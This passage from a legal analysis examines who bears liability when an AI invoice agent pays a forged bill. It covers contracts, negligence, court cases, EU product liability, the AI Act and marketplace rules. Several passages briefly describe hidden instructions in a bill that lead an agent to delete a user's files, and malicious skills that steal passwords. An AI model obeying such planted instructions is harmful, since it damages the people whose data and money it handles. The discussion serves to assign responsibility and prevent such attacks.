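Courts don't enforce every such clause. English law requires many exclusions in a company's standard terms to be reasonable, even when the customer is another business. German law is stricter and generally doesn't let standard terms exclude a company's liability for gross negligence. The joinery could therefore recover more than the €600 cap in some countries, but the lawsuit might cost more than it could hope to recover.

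An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal costs. AI companies commonly indemnify business customers against copyright claims, but that wouldn't help the joinery. Indemnities also tend to cover claims by outsiders, and the joinery's complaint is about its own money. Many terms also require the customer to indemnify the supplier against claims arising from the customer's use of the product.

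Gabison and Xian explain that AI companies want such terms because they can't foresee everything their customers will do with an agent and don't want to take on a risk they can't measure. Contracts let the parties give each risk to whoever can handle it best, but Gabison and Xian point out that legislators and courts first have to make clear who is liable without a contract. A firm with a dozen staff also has little chance of changing a large company's standard terms. It may have more success with a two-person publisher, but that publisher may not have €40,000.

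The joinery's best claim could be against the IT consultant, who knew the firm, wrote the dangerous rule and was paid to do the job competently. Small consultants may also work under simple contracts without a low cap on liability, and some carry professional insurance.

### Was anybody careless?

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the other party owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused a loss that the law compensates. The joinery could reasonably argue the first two points. Invoice fraud is common, so a company selling software that pays bills ought to expect forged ones. The joinery could easily argue that the agent should have stopped when a supplier's account number changed.

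A fake bill is an easier case than many involving AI, because people can foresee it without understanding the model's inner workings. Reed and colleagues note that responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine isn't absolute, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions people took. They cite Andrew Selbst's argument that many AI errors may be unforeseeable unless the system can be explained.

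The type of loss is a bigger obstacle. Courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the claimant has lost only money, without injury or damage to property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss. Courts make exceptions, for instance when someone relies on careless advice from a person who has taken responsibility for it, but the joinery would have a better chance with a contract claim.

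The joinery's own conduct would also reduce what it could recover. The owner had removed the approval step, and nobody phoned the supplier about the new account. If a court found the publisher and the joinery equally to blame, the claim would fall to €20,000, and the cap, if valid, would then limit recovery to €600. The consultant might also argue for a reduction.

The joinery may struggle to prove its claim even if the law is favourable. It needs to know what the agent saw, which instructions the agent followed and which model was running that day. Logs and earlier audit reports could supply some of this information, unless the publisher controls the only copy.

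Agency law expects more from an agent with special skills, so one might expect a higher standard of care from a specialised invoice agent than from a general assistant. Kolt warns that this could encourage large AI companies to sell only general products and leave specialised ones to smaller companies with less money for testing.

### Three decisions about AI systems

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the simplest of the well-known cases. In 2022 the airline's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him.

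In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument. It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to make it accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada said it would comply.

The Air Canada decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts, but they would find its reasoning hard to avoid. A company that uses an agent to deal with customers can't expect them to sue the software. The joinery would have the same problem if its agent promised a customer a free staircase. The tribunal didn't have to decide whether Air Canada could recover the money from the chatbot's supplier, so the decision doesn't help a deployer that wants to pass its loss on to a publisher.

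*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the liability of a software vendor. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over forty and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through the system and got none of them. He sued Workday for discrimination, although the employers made the job offers.

In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in northern California, allowed much of the case to continue. American discrimination laws cover employers' agents, and Lin found it plausible that Workday was such an agent because employers had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged forty and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

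The case suggests that a vendor can't always avoid responsibility by calling its product a tool. How relevant the case is depends on what the vendor does. A publisher that runs a service and decides which bills to pay looks more like Workday than someone who uploads a skill and never hears from its users. But Mobley relies on statutes that specifically mention agents, and he is an outsider whom the software allegedly harmed. No similar statute gives the joinery a claim for its €40,000.

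In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked extensively with one of its characters, died by suicide. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

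Conway also let a claim proceed against Google as an alleged component supplier. Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court ruled on these questions. Another court may disagree with Conway about whether such an app is a product.

Garcia is the most relevant of the three to marketplaces because the plaintiff sued the host and its alleged supplier, not the user who wrote the character. But the case involved a child's death, and product liability law has long covered physical harm. A court could accept all of Conway's reasoning and still refuse to compensate a joinery for lost money. Character.AI's bankruptcy in October 2026 also shows that even a plaintiff who wins may have to wait for payment along with the company's other creditors.

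### The new European rules on defective products

Under product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), numbered 2024/2853, replaces European rules from 1985 and explicitly covers AI systems.

The directive wouldn't cover the €40,000. Only natural persons can claim compensation, and the joinery is a company. Even if the owner traded under her own name, the directive doesn't count pure economic loss as damage. It covers only death or personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work.

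The directive would apply if the forged bill had also contained hidden instructions and the agent had followed them and deleted the owner's family photos from her laptop. She could claim the cost of recovering the photos, because they are private data, but she couldn't claim for the joinery's customer files on the same laptop. If she could restore the photos from a backup for free, she might have no financial loss to claim.

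Software counts as a product whether someone downloads it, runs it in the cloud or subscribes to it as a service, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Information and "the mere source code of software" are not products. A skill could be hard to classify because it may be a plain document that an agent follows. A court could reasonably treat the skill as software or as a component of the agent, and publishers can't be sure which until a court decides.

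Free software is exempt if its author develops and supplies it outside any commercial activity. A hobbyist who uploads a skill to ClawHub would probably qualify. The exemption doesn't cover products that a company gives away for business reasons or in return for users' personal data. If the publisher built the hobbyist's skill into its paid invoice agent, the owner could claim from the publisher for a defect in the skill, but not from the hobbyist.

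Publishers remain responsible for much longer than under the old approach. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from software or updates under its control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so the publisher of a remote invoice service would be liable for a harmful change it made in June to an agent it sold in March. It could also be liable for failing to supply a security update the agent needed. If the publisher supplied the update but the owner ignored it, a court could reduce her compensation.

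If the agent was defective, the fraudster's part in the attack wouldn't reduce the publisher's liability, because a manufacturer has to compensate the victim in full even when an outsider exploits a security weakness. The publisher could argue that current science couldn't have discovered the weakness, but developers have known about hidden instructions for years.

The model provider could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. The owner could then demand the whole amount from either company and leave them to divide it. She would still have to show that the model was defective, which may be difficult when every available model sometimes follows hidden instructions. The agent around it might be defective even if the model isn't, for example because it lets text from an unknown sender trigger a command to delete files.

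It is harder to decide whether a manufacturer controls a third-party add-on. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a television sold as including a video app that the buyer has to download from another company. If the app is defective, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker. But a manufacturer doesn't accept responsibility merely by making it technically possible to connect other products or by recommending certain brands. OpenAI does more than make plugins technically possible, because it reviews them and lists them for use in ChatGPT, but it doesn't present each one as part of ChatGPT, so the text could support either the owner or OpenAI in a dispute.

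### When does a customiser become a manufacturer?

Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, can be liable as the manufacturer of a new product. Product safety rules may define which modifications are substantial. Where they don't, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or makes an existing one worse.

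The consultant's rule about bank details clearly increased the risk of fraud, but it probably wouldn't meet the first test, because a publisher that invites customers to add instructions should expect one like this. If the publisher had instead sold an agent that could only read bills, and the consultant had given it the power to pay them and delete files, the result would look much more like a new product, and the consultant could be liable as its manufacturer.

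A customiser can avoid liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the product the modification didn't affect. If the consultant had changed only the agent's payment rules, and the agent had deleted the photos because of an old fault in its file tool, this defence should work. It would be harder to use after fine-tuning, which can alter model behaviour that nobody meant to change.

Publishers and model providers can't use the same argument about their own modifications. If the publisher replaces the model and the new one makes the agent defective, the publisher can't avoid liability by arguing that the agent worked when the joinery bought it. An update that substantially modifies the agent also makes it count as a new product, with a new ten-year limit on claims starting that day.

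### Getting evidence from the publisher

The owner would normally need evidence that only the publisher has, such as its test results. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence in an understandable form, which may require the company to compile new documents. The court can also order the owner to disclose evidence that the publisher needs, and it must protect trade secrets.

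If a company refuses, the court should presume that its product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet mandatory safety requirements, including any legal requirement to keep logs.

In complex cases, if the owner would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or that it caused the harm, even after disclosure, she has to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why its design makes proof difficult. The publisher can challenge all of this, including the claim that proof is too difficult.

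Contracts can't remove these rights or cap the compensation, so under the directive the publisher's €600 limit wouldn't bind the owner or an injured employee. It could still apply to the joinery's claim for €40,000. A larger manufacturer can agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software company, but that agreement doesn't affect the injured person's claim.

### Which countries have adopted the directive?

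The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The published text originally said "after" 9 December, which would have started coverage a day later. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an update by an international law firm, reports the correction.

People normally can't use an EU directive against a private company until their country has put it into national law. In August, Reed Smith reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished doing so. Another twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

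Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament, the Bundestag, scheduled the vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*). It passed the law that month, and the new rules apply from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Other countries may also have finished since August, but an owner in a country that misses the deadline could have to rely on the old rules for a while.

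National laws will also differ a little, although the directive is meant to produce the same level of protection everywhere. Finland won't let manufacturers argue that a defect was undiscoverable, while Germany will, except for genetic engineering products. Reed Smith found that Finland and Sweden had drafted rules that make it easier to presume a defect, which may conflict with the directive. Nicolas expects the practical consequences for faulty apps to become clear only after the first court decisions.

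### Can the marketplace be liable?

A marketplace operator is an attractive defendant because it usually has more money than a publisher and is easier to find. The closest American precedents concern physical goods that other companies sold through Amazon. Courts have disagreed about whether Amazon was a seller and therefore strictly liable for defects in those goods.

| Decision | Product | Could Amazon be strictly liable? | Main reason |
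|---|---|---|---|
| *Bolger v. Amazon* (California, 2020) | Laptop battery | Yes | It stored the battery, took payment and shipped it |
| *Loomis v. Amazon* (California, 2021) | Hoverboard | Yes | It controlled the sale, though the seller shipped the product |
| *Erie Insurance v. Amazon* (federal appeal court, Maryland law, 2019) | Headlamp | No | It never owned the headlamp |
| *Stiner v. Amazon* (Ohio, 2020) | Caffeine powder | No | It had too little control over the product |
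| *Amazon v. McMillan* (Texas, 2021) | Remote control | No | It never owned the remote control |

The California decisions are based on what Amazon did in the transaction, and their reasoning fits agent marketplaces fairly well. An operator that reviews an agent, takes the payment and runs the software on its own servers has at least as much control as Amazon had over the hoverboard. An open registry that hosts free files has less. The Texas and Maryland decisions depend on ownership, which is an awkward test for software because customers usually receive a licence to the program, not ownership of it.

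All five cases involved injuries, a death or damaged property. They would give the owner some support if an agent had burned down her workshop, but they don't establish that an operator has to repay money lost to fraud.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives American operators a further defence. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If the software company made a false statement about fraud detection in its listing, section 230 would probably protect the operator from a legal claim based on that statement.

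Section 230 gives less protection when the claim concerns a defective product. In *Erie* and *Bolger*, the courts held that it didn't protect Amazon against product liability claims, because the claims concerned Amazon's role in the sale. The statute also doesn't cover information that a service helps to create. When an operator's own model combines a publisher's instructions with a user's request and writes a new answer, the operator has arguably helped to create that answer. Courts have not settled this, and Character Technologies didn't rely on section 230 when it tried to have Garcia's case dismissed.

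The European equivalent is the Digital Services Act's exemption for hosting services. A host isn't liable for illegal material stored by a user if it doesn't know about the material and acts quickly once it does. If another customer had told the marketplace a month earlier that the invoice agent contained code for stealing money, and the operator had left it up, the operator could lose the exemption. The joinery would still need a separate legal ground for claiming its €40,000, because losing the exemption doesn't by itself make the operator liable.

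The product liability directive treats a platform that acts as a manufacturer or importer like any other manufacturer or importer. A platform that acts only as an intermediary faces a narrower risk. It can be liable if it presents a product so that an average consumer would think the platform, or a trader under its control, was supplying it, and then fails to promptly identify a responsible company in the EU. A platform can therefore protect itself by clearly showing who publishes each agent and checking that the publisher has someone responsible in the EU. A registry that knows only a publisher's GitHub username might have trouble doing this, but if the registry is free, the rules on commercial supply may not cover it.

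### Strict, fault-based or shared liability?

Strict liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defect even if the company was careful. The main argument for applying it to AI providers, as Gabison and Xian describe it, is that users often can't tell whether an agent has a dangerous fault and may be unable to fix one they find. The provider can therefore prevent the accident more cheaply, and making it pay gives it a reason to do so.

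The forged bill only partly fits this argument, because the joinery could also have taken a cheap precaution. Suppose that without any precautions each customer loses an average of €40 a year to forged bills. The publisher can spend €1 per customer on an alert for changed account numbers, which halves the losses. The customer can spend €12 a year in staff time on phoning suppliers about new accounts, which prevents 90% of whatever losses remain.

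| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €40 | €40 |
| Alert only | €1 | €20 | €21 |
| Phone calls only | €12 | €4 | €16 |
| Both | €13 | €2 | €15 |

If the publisher has to refund every loss in full, it will add the alert, but the customer has no financial reason to make the calls. If the customer bears every loss, it will make the calls, but the publisher may not add the alert. A rule that reduces compensation for careless customers and makes careless publishers pay could lead them to take both precautions. That rule is the cheapest in the example, but it requires courts to judge what each side should have done. A dispute over €40,000 can easily cost more than the precautions saved.

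Strict liability for the publisher makes more sense when customers can't prevent the harm. The owner could have phoned the timber supplier, but she had no similar way to notice hidden instructions aimed at her photos. Strict liability makes even more sense when the harm falls on outsiders like the supplier, who had no say in which agent the joinery used.

Kolt suggests dividing liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources for repairing it. Resources matter because a company can't pay more than it has. If the two-person publisher has €10,000 and the same forgery costs ten customers €40,000 each, the customers would recover an average of €1,000 each. The threat of a €400,000 judgment is also unlikely to make the publisher ten times as careful as the threat of a €40,000 one, because either would bankrupt it.

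Making the party with the most money pay has its own drawbacks. If operators had to cover every loss caused by a small publisher, they would probably raise fees or exclude uninsured publishers, and many hobbyists would leave. A reasonable compromise might be to make operators pay when they run the agent themselves, present it as their own or ignore a credible warning. An open registry would then have a strong reason to remove a dangerous skill, without having to guarantee every file it hosts.

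When an agent makes a contract, a separate question is who has to honour it. Reed and colleagues cite a model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, which makes the user of an automated system responsible for a transaction unless the other side knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. If the joinery's agent ordered 400 oak boards instead of 40, the firm would have to accept them unless the timber merchant should have spotted the mistake. This rule is fair because it protects honest suppliers without letting others exploit an obvious error. However, a model law has legal force only in countries that adopt it.

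### What insurance covers in 2026

The joinery may have a better chance with its insurer than with any of the parties in the table. Its general liability policy won't help, because such policies cover injuries and property damage suffered by other people. Cover for this kind of loss is usually in a crime or cyber policy, under a heading such as "social engineering fraud", which means tricking someone into sending money.

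This cover often has a much lower limit than the rest of the policy. With a limit of €25,000, the joinery would still lose at least €15,000. Insurers may also refuse to pay if nobody confirmed the new account by phone, which is the step the consultant's rule removed.

Some insurance policies were written with human victims in mind. If the joinery's policy covers fraud only when an employee was deceived, the insurer could argue that nobody was, because only the agent read the bill. The owner should ask the insurer about this in writing before she lets an agent send money.

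Insurers have become more careful about AI in general. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. An insurer that adopts the broadest version won't cover injuries or property damage arising from generative AI. A deployer could therefore renew its policy without noticing that it has lost cover for accidents the old policy included.

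Copies of an agent tend to fail together, which is one reason for caution. A thousand human bookkeepers are unlikely to fall for the same forged bill in the same week, but if a thousand firms use the same agent, a trick that works on one could work on all of them and produce €40 million in losses.

Other insurers now cover AI failures. Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began selling such policies in 2025 with backing from underwriters at Lloyd's of London, and AIUC sells them for agents it has certified. These policies mostly protect the business that sells or runs the agent, so the joinery would benefit only if it bought one itself or had a valid claim against an insured publisher.

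Publishers in Europe also have to check that their insurance policies match the new directive. Reed Smith advises companies to review their product liability, cyber and professional cover for software defects, lost data and psychological injury. An insurer that compensates the owner for her photos may be able to take over her claim against the publisher, so a publisher could face claims from its customers' insurers even if the customers never sue.

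Insurance can also help the owner negotiate with a small publisher. The publisher may refuse unlimited liability but might agree to a €50,000 cap for wrongful payments if its insurer covers that amount. The owner should ask for the insurance certificate and check that it mentions payments made by AI agents.

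## What does the law require of customisers and marketplace operators?

The joinery can claim compensation only after it has lost money. Other laws set duties that apply before anything goes wrong, when someone publishes, adapts or lists an agent. The most detailed of these is the EU's AI Act, which has been taking effect in stages since 2025. It requires very little of anyone who sells or uses an invoice agent, but it would require a great deal of the joinery if the office manager told the same agent to rank job applicants.

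### How the AI Act divides the duties

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) analyses how the Act divides responsibility among suppliers of general-purpose models, providers of systems built on them, and deployers. A system's provider is normally the company that develops it and markets it under its own name, so the publisher of an agent is usually its provider.

| Role | In the joinery's case | Main duties |
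|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | The company that trained the model | Document the model and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it. For the most capable models, also test for large-scale risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Nobody, while the agent only handles bills | Manage risks, keep technical documents, build in logging and human oversight, assess the system against the Act and register it |
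| Deployer of a high-risk system | Nobody, for the same reason | Follow the instructions, have a competent person oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts, or if its intended purpose is listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes hiring, education and judging people's creditworthiness, but not paying suppliers. The Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, so an agent that can lose a firm €40,000 may still not count as high-risk.

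A few duties apply to ordinary agents too. If the invoice agent emails suppliers with questions, its publisher must design it so that the suppliers know they are dealing with an AI. The publisher and the joinery must also help their staff understand AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this last duty less strict this summer.

A ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent starts on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. A publisher breaks the ban if its system exists to make such material, or if the system foreseeably and repeatably makes it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Small publishers are not exempt, so the ban matters to customisers who build image agents on somebody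 else's model.

Gardhouse and colleagues find two weaknesses in how the law divides duties. First, model providers must give the companies that build on their models a good understanding of what the models can do, but a provider might offer only general caveats, and those companies have few ways to demand more. Second, deployers of high-risk systems have fairly light duties, even though they choose an agent's tools and permissions and so may have the most control over what it does.

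### When a customiser becomes the provider

Article 25 of the AI Act sets out three ways a customiser can take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* has the current text, including this summer's amendments.

A company can become the provider of an agent just by putting its own name on it. For example, a recruitment agency that sells another company's applicant-ranking agent under its own brand becomes the provider, even if it changes nothing else. The two companies can agree by contract that the original provider keeps the duties.

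A customiser also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider didn't plan for when it assessed the system, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Letting the ranking agent search applicants' social media accounts would probably qualify.

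The third way is to change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. This is the one that could apply to the joinery.

After any of these changes, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. It still has to help the new provider by supplying technical documents, explaining known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A publisher can therefore avoid having to help by adding one clear sentence to its documents, and the customiser would still have all the duties of a provider.

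The provider of a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the suppliers of its models, tools and components what information and help they will give. People who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. If the joinery used a free CV-reading skill from ClawHub, the skill's author wouldn't have to sign anything or answer questions.

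### From invoices to job applicants

The office manager's €200 rule doesn't make the joinery a provider, because the agent's purpose is still to pay bills. The same goes for the consultant's rule about new bank details. That rule led to a €40,000 loss, but the high-risk requirements would not have prevented it.

Ranking job applicants is on the Annex III list. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) discusses an exception for systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as one that only converts applications to a standard format. The exception wouldn't help the joinery, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people, and scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exception may be narrower than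 many providers expect.

The law firm Arthur Cox says that leaving the final choice to the owner wouldn't change this either. The rule makes sense, because people who receive a ranked list may just work down from the top. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will eventually approve an AI's suggestions without checking them. Splitting the job among several agents wouldn't help, because the draft EU guidelines also cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

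The joinery would therefore probably become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, as well as its deployer. For one vacancy, complying with the law would be far more work than reading the sixty applications. The joinery would have to assess the risks, document how the agent works, test its accuracy and register it in an EU database. It could do the formal assessment without hiring an outside body, and small firms can use a simplified form for the technical documents. It would also have to tell applicants about the system and keep the logs for at least six months.

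A single request less clearly changes the agent's purpose. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider has written about it, so an office manager who pastes in some CVs once may only be misusing the product. A reusable ranking skill, installed for every vacancy, looks much more like a new purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines about these responsibilities and about substantial modification.

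Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system advertised for almost any task counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently rules out high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisement shows the agent sorting CVs. If the publisher's listing said "Does all your office work", the publisher might already be the provider of a high-risk system, and the joinery would be only its deployer. Marketplace descriptions count as sales material, so a publisher who exaggerates what an agent can do may take on legal duties by accident. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

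The high-risk duties have not started yet. The Omnibus moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses on the Annex III list, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The EU delayed the rules partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Data protection and discrimination law already limit how the joinery can rank applicants.

The high-risk rules mostly do not apply to systems that were on the market before the rules took effect, unless someone later makes significant changes to their design. Agents change often, so this exemption may not last long. Replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant design change, though that may depend on how much the agent's behaviour changes.

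### Changing the model itself

A customiser who retrains a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model, with a separate set of duties. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the indicative threshold for this at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. If the customiser can't find out that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model in the Act's most capable class and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A customiser who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification, though extra duties apply to models in the most capable class.

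Writing instructions for a custom GPT or a skill involves no training, so it doesn't make the author a model provider, however much the instructions change the agent's behaviour.

Ordinary fine-tuning also falls far below the threshold. Suppose the publisher trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 invoices, each about 1,000 tokens long. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), this takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold for a model in the most capable class would be more than half a million times higher.

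The threshold spares thousands of small customisers paperwork meant for large laboratories, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. A customiser could deliberately fine-tune a model to weaken its safeguards and stay far below the threshold. That customiser might have duties only if the finished system was high-risk or fell under one of the bans.

### Does the AI Act cover marketplace operators?

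The AI Act has no separate role for marketplaces. An operator that publishes agents under its own name is a provider, so OpenAI would be the provider of its own plugins if they count as AI systems. An operator that only lists other people's agents is harder to classify.

A marketplace operator might count as a distributor, which the EU AI Act defines as a company in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that makes an AI system available in the EU. Distributors of high-risk systems have to check that the product carries the required CE mark and comes with instructions, and must hold it back if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. A marketplace that sells a hiring agent and takes the payment looks much like a distributor, while a site that only links to the publisher's page does not.

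Many listings may not be AI systems under the Act, which defines these as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs. A text file of instructions can't do that by itself. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the companies behind agents' tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, although an agent's abilities and risks depend heavily on those tools. The Act relies mainly on contracts to regulate these companies, and much of ClawHub is exempt even from this because its tools are free.

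Authorities can still involve an operator once they have found a problem. They can order a provider to withdraw a dangerous system and, in some circumstances, ask online services to restrict access to it. These powers work only if somebody notices the problem and the authority has time to act. The EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its tasks in late 2025. People harmed by a system can complain to an authority, but the Act doesn't let them sue under it.

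The Omnibus also changed which authority supervises an AI system. The AI Office supervises most systems made by the same company or corporate group as their underlying model, which would include ChatGPT. A national authority supervises an invoice agent that a two-person company builds on OpenAI's model, even though customers may find both products in the same app.

### The EU's rules for online marketplaces

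The Digital Services Act comes closer to covering what a marketplace does. It has applied in full since February 2024, and it imposes more duties on some kinds of service than on others.

Any service that hosts other people's material must give the public an easy way to report illegal content. It must decide on each report carefully and without undue delay, tell the person who reported the content what it decided, and give the publisher reasons if it removes something. These rules cover a skill that steals passwords, which is clearly illegal, but they don't help with poor quality, because an agent that misreads one invoice in ten is usually legal.

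Stricter duties apply to platforms where consumers can make contracts with traders. Before a trader can offer anything to consumers, the platform must collect the trader's name, address, contact details, payment account and proof of identity, and make its best efforts to check them. It must also show buyers who the trader is and make reasonable efforts to check listings at random against official databases of illegal products.

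If the platform learns that a trader sold something illegal, it has to tell consumers who bought it in the previous six months, explain how they can seek redress and name the trader. If it lacks the buyers' contact details, it has to publish the information. Users of a malicious skill need such a notice, but the operators' own published rules largely omit it.

Agent marketplaces can fall under these duties, and the Commission already treats the big mobile app stores as online platforms. But several of the conditions fit agents badly:

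- The duties protect consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. The joinery isn't one, and a catalogue that sells only to businesses falls outside the trader rules altogether.
- A hobbyist who gives away a skill isn't a trader, so ClawHub wouldn't have to identify most of its publishers.
- The duty to inform buyers covers people who purchased something. Someone who installed a free skill may not count.
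- Companies with fewer than fifty staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are exempt from most of the platform duties, though they still have to handle reports of illegal content.

OpenAI's directory is a borderline case. It is large enough and open to consumers, but publishers sell digital subscriptions on their own websites. A court would have to decide whether the directory lets consumers make contracts with traders or only introduces the two.

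Once the Commission designates a platform with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the platform must also assess and reduce the risks its service creates and pay for an independent audit. If an AI system is part of such a platform, the Omnibus makes these assessments and audits the starting point for examining it and gives the Commission the powers of an AI Act authority. An agent marketplace inside a very large platform could therefore face much closer supervision than a standalone one.

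### Rules outside the EU

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. If an operator advertised that it checked every plugin for malware but didn't, that would probably be deceptive. The agency has used its powers against app stores. In 2016 a federal judge found Amazon liable for charging parents for purchases that children made without permission in other companies' apps. The case concerned Amazon's own billing, so it doesn't establish a general duty to inspect what other companies sell.

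The federal INFORM Consumers Act requires online marketplaces to verify sellers' identities, but only for high-volume sellers of physical goods. It therefore doesn't require identity checks on sellers of AI agents, even agents that handle payments.

State laws do not cover most agent marketplaces, for other reasons. Gardhouse and colleagues note that California's and New York's laws on advanced AI apply to large developers, so they do not cover small companies that publish capable agents. Utah's 2025 app store law deals with children's ages and parental consent, but it defines an app store by downloads to mobile devices, so it would not cover a registry of skills for desktop computers.

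The UK has a voluntary code of practice for app stores, first published in 2022. Under the code, operators should check apps against basic security and privacy requirements, show users which permissions an app needs and why, and give people a way to report malicious apps. Once an operator has verified that an app is clearly malicious, it should take the app down within 48 hours. The code was written for phone and computer apps, but a skill registry could follow nearly all of these provisions with little adaptation.

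Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, launched in January 2026, is also voluntary. It advises organisations that deploy agents, including those that buy them, to limit an agent's access to tools and data, decide when a person must approve an action, and allow connections only to approved services. It affects marketplaces indirectly. If the joinery followed the advice, it would keep a short list of permitted add-ons instead of letting the bookkeeper install the first search result.

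China has binding rules for companies that distribute apps. Its 2022 provisions on mobile apps require distribution platforms to verify publishers' identities and review apps. They cover app stores and platforms for mini-programs and browser plugins. Since January 2023, app stores have also had to check that synthetic-media apps have completed any required security assessment and registration. Since September 2025, they have had to ask whether an app generates AI content and, if it does, check its labelling. Agent add-ons resemble browser plugins closely enough that similar duties could apply to them. But the same system requires platforms to police political content, so a country that wants only security checks would need to copy it selectively.

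### Six duties for marketplaces

*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) proposes duties that would apply directly to marketplace operators. It is an opinion piece by someone who works on platform governance, and it does not test whether the duties work. The table below applies each duty to the joinery and compares it with the closest rule already described.

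| Proposed duty | For the invoice agent | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verified publisher signature | The joinery can see who published each version and whether it has changed | EU identity checks on traders who sell to consumers |
| Clear access disclosures, with minimal permissions | The listing says that the agent reads one mailbox folder and drafts payments | The UK code, which is voluntary |
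| Restricted defaults for risky actions | The agent can't send fifty payments in a minute | AI Act human oversight, for high-risk systems only |
| Activity history that users can read | The bookkeeper can see which bills the agent opened and what it did with them | AI Act logs, for high-risk systems only |
| A working kill switch | The operator can disable the payment tool, and it really stops | Official requests to restrict access |
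| Removal deadlines and notice to users | The joinery hears quickly that version 2.3 was malicious | The UK's 48-hour limit and the EU's notice to buyers |

Bouzoukas also says that before distributing add-ons widely, a marketplace should be able to show from its own records what ran, what access it had at the time, what it changed and when it was stopped. In the article's example, a finance team installs an add-on to reconcile invoices, and a week later a supplier reports that a confidential attachment has leaked. Nobody can show which add-on sent the attachment, or whether disabling that add-on would stop the leak.

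After the forged bill, such records could have shown which version of the agent paid the €40,000, that it had permission to pay without approval, and when somebody switched it off. They might also help providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents, as the AI Act requires. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that providers may struggle to establish what caused an incident when several companies each hold part of the information. But the operator's records might not include the consultant's rule about bank details, because it was a private change to the joinery's copy of the agent.

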